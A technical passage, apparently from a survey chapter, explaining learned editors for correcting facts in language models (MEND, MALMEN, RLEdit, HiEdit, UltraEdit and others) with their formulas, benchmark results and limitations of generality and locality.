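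With the vectors from the table, the raw gradient has u′ = u = (1, 2, 3). Its dot product is 14 with the edited input, 11 with a similar input (1, 2, 2), which could come from a paraphrase, and 6 with an unrelated input (−2, 1, 2). Plain fine-tuning would therefore disturb the unrelated input almost half as much as the edited one. Raising the first entry of u′ from 1 to 4 changes the three products to 17, 14 and 0, so the edit still affects the question and its paraphrase but not the unrelated input.

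A real network has many layers and many unrelated inputs, so no vector will avoid all of those inputs. Still, the calculation shows how changing two vectors can improve generality and locality at once. The editor has to learn which changes do this for inputs it has never processed.

### The editor network

MEND joins u and δ into one long vector e₀ and passes it through two blocks:

e₁ = e₀ + ReLU(c₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁e₀ + k) + o₁)

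e₂ = e₁ + ReLU(c₂ ⊙ U₂V₂e₁ + o₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. U₁, V₁, U₂ and V₂ are long, narrow matrices, so the editor's size grows in proportion to the base model's width rather than its square. The vector k is a trained constant. Splitting e₂ in two gives u′ and δ′.

Layers whose weight matrices have the same shape share one editor, which limits the number of new weights. Each layer has its own scales c₁ and c₂ and offsets o₁ and o₂, which allow the editor to specialise somewhat. In transformer language models, Mitchell and colleagues edit the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These layers contain matrices of two shapes, so two sets of editor weights are enough.

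At the start of training, U₁ and U₂ contain only zeros, so both ReLU terms are zero and the editor returns its input unchanged. MEND therefore starts close to plain fine-tuning and learns to depart from it, whereas a randomly initialised editor would first have to learn to use the gradient. V₁ and V₂ start with random values, because if both factors were zero, neither would receive a training signal.

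The vectors u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so MEND also rescales them before they enter the network. It normalises each entry to a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training edits.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient into two vectors, as MEND does, and can use MEND's blocks to compute the updates. It adds another network that takes these vectors as input and selects which layers to edit for each correction.

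### Making an edit and training the editor

Once MEND has its editor, correcting the name of the prime minister takes six steps:

1. Run the base model on "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and store the input u that reaches each editable layer.
2. Compute the loss for the target label, −log p("Boris Johnson").
3. Work back from the loss to obtain δ for each of those layers.
4. Feed each token's u and δ to the editor, which returns u′ and δ′.
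5. Add up the products δ′u′ᵀ over all tokens, multiply by the step size α, which training has set separately for each layer, and subtract the result from W.
6. Return the model with its new weights.

MEND does this once and does not check whether the edit worked. In a classifier, the target label influences the editor only through δ. In a model that writes text, the words of the target also pass through the layers, so they affect u as well. The editor does not receive the question or the answer as text in either case.

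To train the editor, the program draws an edit pair, an equivalent input x_eq with its answer y_eq, and an unrelated input x_loc. It performs the edit and then computes two losses with the edited weights θ′:

L_edit = −log p(y_eq | x_eq, θ′)

L_loc = KL(p(· | x_loc, θ) ‖ p(· | x_loc, θ′))

Training minimises 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc, with the same weighting in all experiments. The editor makes the edit using the gradient from one wording of a question, and L_edit measures the result on another wording. An editor that memorised only the exact question would therefore score badly.

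MEND also avoids the second derivatives that make ENN so demanding. The vectors u and δ come from the unedited base model and do not depend on the editor's weights, so training backpropagates only from the losses to the edited weights, then through u′ and δ′ into the editor.

As with KnowledgeEditor, the target labels in training need only be plausible. One edit in the data might change the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa. Mitchell and colleagues consider such an example useful because someone might really want to correct a person's birthplace. The editor worked reliably when they tested it on real errors with true answers. They describe the training set as specifying the types of edits that the editor will make. The set for continuing passages of text contained about 68,000 examples.

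### Whether this is meta-learning

De Cao and colleagues say KnowledgeEditor has the advantage of not needing meta-learning, but the survey by Mazzia and colleagues classifies it as a meta-learning method, along with ENN and MEND. De Cao and colleagues mean that the base model doesn't need the special training beforehand that ENN requires. Mazzia and colleagues apply the term to the editor, which trains on thousands of small correction problems so that it can solve a new one quickly.

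The survey is right by the definition of meta-learning used here. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) describes MEND with the same two loops as MAML, except that MEND's outer loop adjusts only the editor. Authors can avoid the argument by naming the method after its architecture, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does with the label "hypernetwork-based".

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, explain what the outer loop can learn. Many different changes to the weights would make the model answer "Boris Johnson", but they would affect its answers to other questions differently. The edit pair does not determine which change is best, so a learned editor relies on a preference built in by training.

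As their papers describe them, KnowledgeEditor and MEND train on edit pairs and unrelated inputs, with losses computed on the edited model, so they don't need examples of well-edited models. Ye and colleagues doubt that this approach can go far because they think the hypernetwork needs many such examples, which nobody has, but that objection does not fit these two editors. A fairer objection is that an editor can only be as good as the losses used to train it.

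Results from PropMEND support this. Liu and colleagues kept MEND's kind of editor but changed both loops. In the inner loop, the gradient comes from predicting each next word of a plain statement, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", so the new fact need not be written as a question and answer. The outer loop uses questions that follow from the statement, such as what year the prime minister was born. Both methods were tested on a one-billion-parameter model with the same training data and edited layers. On questions whose answers did not appear in the statement, MEND scored 8.2%, slightly below the unedited model's 9.2%, and PropMEND scored 19.3%.

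### Single edits in the original experiments

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with four alternatives on models including some of the largest publicly available in 2021. The figures measure edit success, which combines reliability and generality.

| Base model | Task | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | ENN | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million | Fact-checking | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | >0.99 |
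| BART-base, 139 million | Question answering | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| distilGPT-2, 82 million | Continuing text | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Continuing text | 0.55 | 0.40 | – | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Continuing text | 0.80 | 0.36 | – | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL, 2.8 billion | Question answering | 0.58 | 0.55 | – | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | Question answering | 0.87 | 0.85 | – | 0.04 | 0.89 |

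ENN matched or beat MEND on the small models, and on text continuation it also raised perplexity less, by 0.094 compared with 0.225 for MEND. But MEND worked on all seven models, including the four that were too large for ENN.

The case against fine-tuning is weaker than the table's first rows suggest. On T5-XXL, the largest model, MEND led fine-tuning by two percentage points. On GPT-J it led by eight points and raised perplexity less, by 0.031 compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

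None of the methods lowered the two T5 models' accuracy by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these models had not finished learning to answer questions, so an edit also served as "task specification", giving them a little more training on the task itself. A single edit pair may thus have trained the model on the kind of answer to give as well as on the particular fact.

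KnowledgeEditor did well on BERT and BART but failed almost completely on the large models. It also did poorly on distilGPT-2, the smallest model, where the target was a ten-token continuation rather than a label or a short answer, so size is not the only cause. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that translating text into weight changes is difficult, and that KnowledgeEditor suffers because its network does not take the gradient as input. They also blame its rank-one scale and bias, which have the same limited form however much information the edit contains.

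That last explanation needs a qualification, because rescaling the rows and columns of a gradient does not reduce it to rank one. KnowledgeEditor's updates can therefore be about as complex as the gradient. Unlike MEND, however, KnowledgeEditor cannot treat the tokens of an edit differently, because it applies one scale to the sum of their gradients.

The settings may have contributed too. Mitchell and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate De Cao and colleagues had used. But KnowledgeEditor again did badly on GPT-J in a 2023 comparison by Yao and colleagues, whose figures Mazzia and colleagues reproduce. Only 6.6% of its edits succeeded on one set of questions and 13.4% on another. MEND reached 45.6% and 73.8%, still below fine-tuning's 54.7% and 99.9%.

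### Which parts of MEND matter

Mitchell and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of MEND, one at a time, and edited distilGPT-2 and BART-base again.

| Version of MEND | Edit success, continuing text | Rise in perplexity | Edit success, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 |
| Separate editor for every layer | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 |
| Without normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
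| Without the identity start | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| Changes only u | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| Changes only δ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
| Changes only the shorter vector | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

Normalisation and identity initialisation matter most in MEND. Without either one, text edits mostly failed and training took about ten times as long. MEND's success therefore depends as much on these two as on decomposing the gradient, which only makes the editor computationally practical. Sharing editors between layers reduces performance very little.

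The versions scored similarly on question answering. Even the one without normalisation scored 0.97, compared with 0.02 on text, so a high question-answering score is weak evidence that an editor is well designed.

Mitchell and colleagues take the last row as a sign that MEND could extend to models with hundreds of billions of weights, since the editor would then handle only the shorter of the two vectors. Edit success holds up at 0.80, but perplexity rises more than twice as much as with the complete version, so using only the shorter vector makes the edits less local.

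MEND's success also depended on which layers it edited. Editing the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, lowered its success from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. KnowledgeEditor, which could change almost any weight matrix, changed BART's attention layers most. The two editors were applied to different models under different constraints, so neither result shows where a language model stores its facts.

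### A stricter test of the same edits

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) question how researchers usually score edits. They tested MEND and other methods on newer models, one edit at a time. On Llama-2-7b-chat, using the question set that De Cao and Mitchell had also used, MEND's reliability was 97% under the usual evaluation but 29% when the edited model had to answer as it would in normal use. On Mistral-7b the drop was smaller, from 98% to 72%.

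Much of the gap comes from two scoring practices. One is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer up to each word and checks only whether it predicts the next one. A model that would have begun with "Theresa" can still get credit for "Johnson", because the test has already supplied "Boris". The other is cutting the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

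Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each habit on Llama-3-8b, whose architecture was incompatible with MEND. For a variant of fine-tuning, letting the model stop by itself reduced reliability from 100% to 20% when the prompt contained only the question, and from 75% to 53% when it also contained task instructions.

Fine-tuning does not always beat MEND on the stricter test. On Llama-2, the same fine-tuning variant beat MEND on all three question sets, scoring 56% against 29% on the set above. On Mistral, MEND won on that set by 72% to 44%, lost clearly on the second and came within two points on the third.

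## What an edit costs, and what happens with many edits

Learned editors make each correction quickly because most of the computation is done in advance. The table shows what each method needs before its first edit and what it uses for each edit. It includes ROME, which has no trained editor. ROME looks for the layer that holds a fact about a named subject and calculates a change to that layer's weights directly.

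| Method | Data needed beforehand | What training produces | Used for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | Nothing | Edit pair; up to 100 gradient steps |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | None | Nothing | Edit pair and unrelated inputs; up to 100 gradient steps |
| ENN | Edit pairs, ordinary training inputs | A changed base model | Edit pair; one to ten gradient steps |
| KnowledgeEditor | Edit pairs, unrelated inputs, paraphrases if available | An editor for one base model | Edit pair and the model's present answer; one forward and one backward pass |
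| MEND | Edit pairs, paraphrases, unrelated inputs | An editor for one base model | Edit pair; one forward and one backward pass |
| ROME | Text for measuring a layer's usual inputs | Nothing | A statement with its subject marked; a search over many steps |

The usual training sets for learned editors contain about 105,000 examples for fact-checking and 244,000 for question answering. Mitchell and colleagues trained MEND for up to 500,000 steps, with ten edits in each, and stopped early if the results had not improved for 20,000 steps. Training took less than a day on one graphics card, even for models with more than ten billion weights.

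Once the editor is trained, edits are very fast. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) timed 10,000 edits on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. MEND took 98 seconds (roughly 0.01 seconds per edit), and ROME took about 12 hours (roughly 4.3 seconds per edit). The 98 seconds cannot include training the editor. If training takes a full day, ROME could make about 20,000 edits before MEND makes its first. A learned editor is therefore worth training only for someone who expects to make a great many corrections of the same kind, and only if the edits still work in such numbers.

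Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In full precision, the weights of T5-XXL alone filled the largest graphics card that Mitchell and colleagues had, so they used a more compact number format. The editor itself adds little memory. The two networks in Wang and colleagues' HiEdit have about 158 million weights together, or 2% of the eight billion in the model they edit.

### Why simultaneous edits interfere

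To apply several edits at once, MEND computes an update for each edit separately and adds the updates together. Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with ENN on BART-base, training each method for the number of simultaneous edits used in the test.

| Edits at once | MEND: edit success (%) | MEND: accuracy lost (points) | ENN: edit success (%) | ENN: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
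| 1 | 98 | 0.2 | 99 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 97 | 0.5 | 94 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 89 | 1.1 | 35 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 78 | 1.1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 125 | 67 | 1.2 | 11 | 0.6 |

The paper reports two inconsistent results for MEND with 25 edits. The text gives a success rate of 96% with less than 1% loss of accuracy, while the table gives the 89% and 1.1 points shown here. MEND does far better than ENN on either set of figures. ENN lost less accuracy with many edits, but that is not much of an advantage because most of its edits failed. The limit of one gradient step may also have hurt ENN more as the number of edits grew.

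MEND declines with many edits because each edit changes a layer's output for any input v in proportion to u′ · v. When MEND adds up many updates, each edited input is changed by its own edit and by every other edit whose u′ is not at right angles to that input.

Edits for similar inputs can interfere when their updates are added. In a layer that outputs a single number, suppose the first edit should raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 0), and the second should lower it by 1 for the similar input (0.8, 0.6). Applied separately, the updates (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) do this. Their sum, (0.2, −0.6), raises the first output by only 0.2 and lowers the second by only 0.2, a fifth of the intended changes. If both edits were meant to raise the output by 1, the sum would be (1.8, 0.6) and would raise both outputs by 1.8 instead of 1.

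Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute MEND's poor results with many edits to this kind of cancellation. They also argue that summing makes sense for ordinary gradients, because each training example's gradient estimates the same average gradient, but not for an editor's updates, which don't estimate a shared quantity. This second argument is weaker for MEND as Mitchell and colleagues tested it, because the editor was trained with its updates summed and could learn to compensate. The falling scores suggest that it did so only partly.

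### Combining updates by least squares

Tan and colleagues kept MEND's editor and replaced the sum. In their method, MALMEN, the editor still proposes an update ΔWⱼ for each token j, but MALMEN uses it only to calculate the intended change for that token's own input, dⱼ = ΔWⱼuⱼ. It then looks for a single update that comes as close as possible to making all these changes:

minimise ‖ΔW·U − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

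The columns of U are the inputs uⱼ, and the columns of D are the intended changes dⱼ. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

ΔW = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In the example with opposite edits, the solution for λ = 0 is (1, −3), which raises the first output by exactly 1 and lowers the second by exactly 1. But this update is much larger than the sum, so it changes the output for an unrelated input (0, 1) by −3 instead of −0.6. The term with λ limits the size of the update, and MALMEN learns λ for each layer during training.

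When there are fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, UUᵀ has no inverse, and the λ term also makes the calculation possible in that case. When Tan and colleagues removed the term and made 512 edits at once, training on BERT-base stopped with an error, and none of the edits to GPT-2, a small text generator, succeeded.

They also tested MALMEN with the original summing in place of least squares. For 512 edits to GPT-2, reliability was 52% with summing and 99.7% with least squares, and the figures on paraphrases were 51% and 96%. On BERT-base, least squares raised reliability from 79% to 93%. It also raised accuracy on unrelated inputs from 73% to 90% on BERT-base and hardly changed it on GPT-2, so the risk of larger updates did not materialise in these tests.

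The other obstacle to large batches is the memory needed for training. Until MEND's backward pass reaches the editor, the program has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token of every edit. Tan and colleagues split this calculation into two stages:

1. The program runs the edited model on paraphrases and unrelated inputs, a few at a time, and adds up the gradient G of the losses for each edited weight matrix. G is the same size as the matrix, however many edits there are.
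2. The formula G(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹uⱼ gives the gradient for each intended change dⱼ. The program passes the stored vectors through the editor again, a few at a time, and uses these gradients to train it.

This gives the same result as one long backward pass. The editor processes every token twice, but memory use grows only slowly with the number of edits.

With these two changes, MALMEN made 16,384 edits to GPT-J at once, which took 12.25 hours on one graphics card, including the training. MEMIT, an extension of ROME for editing many facts at once, took 33.75 hours. MALMEN's edits were also more successful than MEMIT's, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was always within two points of the best method's. At similar performance, MALMEN could handle more than a hundred times as many edits to GPT-J as MEND.

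MALMEN succeeds partly because it processes only the tokens at which the model outputs the answer. For 8,192 edits to GPT-J, this raised reliability from 94.0% to 99.7% and cut the time from 7.2 hours to 4.4. Training computation still grows in proportion to the number of facts.

### Why a fixed editor fails as the weights change

MALMEN works best when all the corrections are available at once, but people usually find errors over time. If a model gets a batch of corrections each week, then from the second week on the editor has to edit weights that differ from the original ones it was trained on.

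The vectors u and δ both depend on the current weights. An edit to one layer changes the inputs u of every later layer. It also changes the gradients δ of every earlier layer, because these pass back through the edited weights. The editor therefore receives vectors unlike those it trained on, and its updates get worse. Poor updates move the weights further from the original, which makes the next vectors differ even more from the training vectors.

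In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that learned editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits. They tested several methods with 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, the question set De Cao and Mitchell also used. AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME and MEMIT, restricts each update to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. The times are averages that include training or other preparation.

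| Method | Reliability (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Unrelated questions (%) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained regularly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.93 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.28 |
| MALMEN, retrained regularly | 12.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 9.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.5 | 29.1 | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 | 0.22 |

After MEND's edits, the model could no longer answer any of the questions, including unrelated ones. Retraining the editor on the current weights after every three batches hardly helped, so an outdated editor can't be the whole explanation. A retrained editor fits the current weights, but it isn't trained to preserve earlier edits and can't undo damage already done to the base model.

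Weight drift does not always make an editor unreliable. On Gemma-2-9B, the original MALMEN editor still had 94.6% reliability on fact-checking after 8,000 edits, close to RLEdit's 95.4%. On ZsRE, its reliability with the same model was only 46.6%.

### Training on whole sequences of edits

Li and colleagues' method, RLEdit, trains the editor on sequences of edits instead of isolated ones. The editor makes each edit on the weights left by the previous one, so it learns from models at many stages of drift.

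They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The state is the current weights together with the new edit pair, the action is the update, and the reward for edit t is a negative loss:

rₜ = −(L_base + L_back + η‖ΔWₜ‖²)

L_base combines the loss on a paraphrase of the edited input with a KL penalty for departing from the original model on an unrelated input. L_back applies the same two losses to the previous ten edits, with weights of 0.95, 0.95² and so on, so the editor also learns to preserve recent corrections. The last term penalises large updates. Training adds up the rewards over the whole sequence before adjusting the editor.

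RLEdit is closer to MEND than its reinforcement learning terminology suggests. The reward is a differentiable loss with its sign reversed, and the program backpropagates from the total into the editor. In effect, RLEdit's outer loop covers a sequence of edits, while MEND's covers a single edit.

Tests with parts of the method removed support this view. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, reliability was 88.7% with the complete method and 0.6% without the sequence training. Removing L_back did not change reliability but lowered the score on paraphrases by 2.7 points. Removing the penalty on large updates changed every score by less than a point. So almost all of the benefit came from training on changing weights, and the details of the reward mattered little.

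RLEdit is fast largely because its training is short and needs relatively few sequences. However, very large batches used a lot of memory, and with very many small batches the training became unstable and often failed to converge.

On ZsRE, with edits made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit was more reliable than RLEdit on shorter sequences, by 94.5% to 88.7% after 2,000 edits and 89.6% to 86.5% after 10,000. RLEdit led by 87.8% to 84.4% after 15,000 edits and by 91.4% to 77.7% after 20,000. It was also more accurate on unrelated questions at every length. On CounterFact, a test that replaces true facts with false ones, AlphaEdit handled paraphrases better at every length where both methods were run, by 94% to 62% after 2,000 edits and 75% to 62% after 10,000.

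### Choosing which layers to edit

HiEdit, which adds a network for selecting layers, also trains over whole sequences of edits. For ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, this network chooses six of twelve candidate weight matrices for each edit. Its reward is the reward for editing the chosen layers minus the reward for editing all of them, so it is positive only when the smaller edit works better. Choosing the top six is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the choice as if it were the network's underlying scores.

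Wang and colleagues made 8,000 edits one at a time, so they made twenty times as many separate changes to the weights as Li and colleagues did. The last column shows how well the model retained the earliest edits, averaged over the original questions and their paraphrases.

| Base model | Method | Reliability (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Unrelated questions (%) | Earliest edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
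| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unedited | 32.8 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaEdit | 15.8 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RLEdit | 69.1 | 65.9 | 25.2 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HiEdit | 82.1 | 78.4 | 32.4 | 68.7 |

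HiEdit's gain in reliability over RLEdit is large on Gemma-2 and tiny on Llama-3, where HiEdit mainly helps with unrelated questions and old edits. AlphaEdit had 87% reliability on Llama-3 after 8,000 edits in batches of 20, but only 16% when the edits came one at a time. These AlphaEdit results come from different papers, but they suggest that the number of separate updates matters at least as much as the number of facts, so it is probably better to apply corrections in batches when they can wait.

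After 8,000 edits with HiEdit, Llama-3 answered more unrelated questions correctly than before any editing, so its behaviour had changed, though for the better. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that editing T5 also trained it on the task itself, and the same effect could explain this result.

Wang and colleagues also compared HiEdit with choosing layers at random, but they seem to have mixed two versions of their editor. They say the comparison uses editors built like MEND's, but the figures for HiEdit match those they give elsewhere for the MALMEN version. When both use the MEND version, HiEdit scores 42% on unrelated questions, compared with 30% or 34% for random choice and 27% for editing every layer. For the earliest edits, HiEdit scores 74%, random choice 70% or 68%, and editing every layer 63%. Learning which layers to edit helps, but for the earliest edits about half of the improvement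 comes from editing fewer layers.

Scores on CounterFact depend heavily on the scoring rule. The usual rule counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, and by that rule HiEdit succeeded on 66.5% of edits to Llama-3 and RLEdit on 66.4%. When the words of the new answer had to be the model's top choice, the figures fell to 31.7% and 27.9%. Both editors also reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 22% to about 11%. Even the best of these editors therefore cannot yet reliably make thousands of single corrections.

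### Editing without a trained editor

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, question whether an editor needs training at all. Their method starts from the same two vectors as MEND, the layer's input u and the gradient δ, taken where the model outputs the answer. UltraEdit rescales them, using a mean and standard deviation for each entry that it updates with every batch of edits. If ũ and δ̃ are the rescaled vectors, the intended change for each edit is:

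d = −η‖ũ‖²δ̃

UltraEdit then uses MALMEN's least-squares formula, with λ set to 1, to combine the intended changes. MEND's editor returns its normalised input unchanged at the start of training, so UltraEdit is close to MALMEN with an untrained editor and normalisation that is updated as the weights change. It needs no edit dataset, paraphrases or unrelated inputs beforehand, but it still needs a target label for every edit, because δ comes from the loss on that label.

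UltraEdit needs to keep updating the mean and standard deviation it uses for normalisation. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, its reliability averaged 84.5% over three models, compared with 36.2% without any normalisation and 1.1% with the mean and standard deviation frozen. This may partly explain why MEND, which normalises with fixed values from its training data, fails on long sequences of edits, but the experiment did not test MEND.

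Gu and colleagues compared UltraEdit with RLEdit after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. Each cell gives reliability, accuracy on paraphrases and accuracy on unrelated inputs, in that order.

| Base model | Test | RLEdit (%) | UltraEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 73.3 / 68.9 / 22.0 | 78.0 / 72.4 / 27.1 |
| GPT-J | Fact-checking | 14.3 / 13.7 / 14.1 | 97.5 / 96.4 / 79.7 |
| Mistral-7B | ZsRE | 72.6 / 68.9 / 23.2 | 85.3 / 80.8 / 47.4 |
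| Mistral-7B | Fact-checking | 92.4 / 91.4 / 71.9 | 97.9 / 96.1 / 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | 91.3 / 89.7 / 41.9 | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fact-checking | 94.0 / 90.7 / 68.7 | 95.4 / 91.9 / 67.1 |

UltraEdit scores highest on every measure with GPT-J and Mistral. On Llama-3, RLEdit is slightly better at making ZsRE edits and at preserving unrelated answers in fact-checking. RLEdit's 14% on GPT-J is far out of line with its other fact-checking results, so something probably went wrong in training. UltraEdit avoids that risk because it needs no training. It is also more than seven times as fast as the previous leading method and uses less than a quarter of the memory, which lets it edit a seven-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

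Gu and colleagues then made two million edits to Llama-3-8B with facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. Reliability was 83.5%, compared with 85.7% after 20,000 Wikidata edits. They tested the model's general abilities on four benchmarks after 20,000 ZsRE edits and found almost no change, but they did not repeat these tests after two million edits.

UltraEdit's results make it hard to justify training an editor for large batches of factual corrections. The case for training is stronger when edits must take effect one at a time, as in HiEdit's tests. Wang and colleagues did not include UltraEdit in those tests, so it is unclear whether UltraEdit or HiEdit would do better there.

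## How far a correction spreads

After the correction about the UK's prime minister, the model should correctly answer both "Who is the UK PM?" and "In what year was the UK's prime minister born?" Papers on editing call both of these generalisation, and they use the same word when an editor works on unfamiliar edits. The table lists four widths of generalisation, from narrowest to widest.

| Width | Example | What someone has to supply |
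|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "Who is the UK PM?" | One edit pair |
| Implied facts | "In what year was the UK's prime minister born?" | One edit pair, or a statement of the new fact |
| New kinds of edit | An editor trained on facts has to change a chatbot's opinion of bananas | An edit pair of the new kind |
| New tasks | Writing a title for any article | An instruction |

Testing on paraphrases and implied facts shows how a single edit changes the base model. Testing on a new kind of edit shows how well the editor handles edit pairs unlike those it was trained on. In both cases the editor is given the correct answer for the edit, but a new task given only by instructions doesn't include one.

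### Paraphrases and near neighbours

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND's generality only on paraphrases. They reworded questions and factual claims by machine-translating them into another language and back. For text continuation, they removed up to half of the passage from its beginning. The prime minister edit passes this kind of test. But the edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the model's answer for president of Mexico also made him its answer for vice president, an office Mexico no longer has.

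Their examples from a larger model, with 770 million weights, include errors in both directions.

| Edit | Other question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the Mustang? | Ford | Ford |
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the F-150? | Ford | Opel (wrong) |
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the Golf? | Volkswagen | Opel (wrong) |
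| Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller* | What artist recorded *Dark Side of the Moon*? | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |
| Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller* | What band recorded *Back in Black*? | AC/DC | Michael Jackson (wrong) |
| Skidmore, Owings & Merrill designed the Burj Khalifa | What firm did the Burj Khalifa? | Jumeirah Group | Jumeirah Group (wrong) |

Similar wording does not explain which answers changed. All the car questions had the same form, yet the answers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler did not change. The question about *Back in Black* asked for a "band", while the *Thriller* question asked for an "artist", and its answer changed anyway. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

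MEND's training barely penalizes the editor for them. For each practice edit, the program samples the unrelated input independently of the edit, so the two are almost always about different things. If one random question in 10,000 were close enough to the edit for its answer to change, with a KL divergence of 2, such questions would add only 0.0002 to the average locality loss. Every practice edit also comes with a paraphrase, so training rewards the editor for spreading the new answer to similar inputs.

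Training makes the product u′ · v, and so the edit's effect, large for paraphrases and small for random questions, but it hardly ever includes a question that resembles the edited one and should keep its old answer. Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that their unrelated inputs were too easy and suggest searching for harder ones. Drawdown is also measured on random inputs, so a low value does not rule out errors on these similar questions.

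Editing through the prompt, which gives the model the new fact and some examples without changing its weights, can have a similar problem. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn which examples to include. When the reward depended only on the success of the edit, the system tended to drop the examples that protect neighbouring facts, such as the name of the newest iPad when the edit is about the newest iPhone. Their own version also penalises changes to neighbouring facts and failures on paraphrased questions. On a three-billion-parameter model, it preserved 63.4% of neighbouring facts, up from 41.0%, and edit success rose from 87.1% to 91.1%. It could also choose from more kinds of example, so the penalties may not account for the whole gain.

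### Images that fail in the same way

Because a photograph has no paraphrases, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, tested whether a correction carries over to other pictures that a classifier gets wrong. One group in their benchmark contains volleyball pictures that the model misclassified as basketball. They edited the model on one picture and tested it on the rest of the group. The benchmark has 16 such groups, with 2,354 photographs in all, and two groups of AI-generated pictures, one in the style of oil paintings and one with stage lighting.

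This test is somewhat broader than one with paraphrases, because the pictures show different scenes. But all the photographs in a group share the same correct label and the same wrong label from the model. An edit that made the model label every image "volleyball" would get a perfect score, so the test is of little use without a good measure of locality.

Their hypernetwork learns where to edit and leaves the rest to gradient descent. It takes the model's internal features for the picture and outputs a mask m of zeros and ones:

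θ′ = θ + m ⊙ Δθ

Δθ is the change from gradient descent, and a zero in the mask leaves a weight unchanged. Training doesn't require a collection of real errors, because the program makes practice cases by pasting a small patch from one picture onto another. The patch tends to shift the model's prediction, and the practice correction restores the original prediction. The outer loss is the KL divergence from the original prediction plus a penalty on the size of the mask. To make a real correction, someone still has to supply the picture's true label.

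This loss includes no unrelated inputs, so the method relies on small edits doing little damage. De Cao and colleagues tried limiting how far the weights moved, but this did not protect other answers, which gives some reason to doubt that small edits are safe. However, the locality test was unusually demanding. It used 2,071 pictures for which the model's two highest probabilities differed by less than five percentage points, so a slight disturbance could change the label.

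Yang and colleagues found that their method gave the best tradeoff between carrying edits over to the group and preserving these borderline labels. KnowledgeEditor and MEND changed too many borderline labels after edits on real photographs, and their edits carried over poorly among the AI-generated pictures. Choosing the right weights mattered most for very small edits. Random masks of the same size did significantly worse when the edit covered less than 1.65% of the model's weights.

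### Facts that follow from an edit

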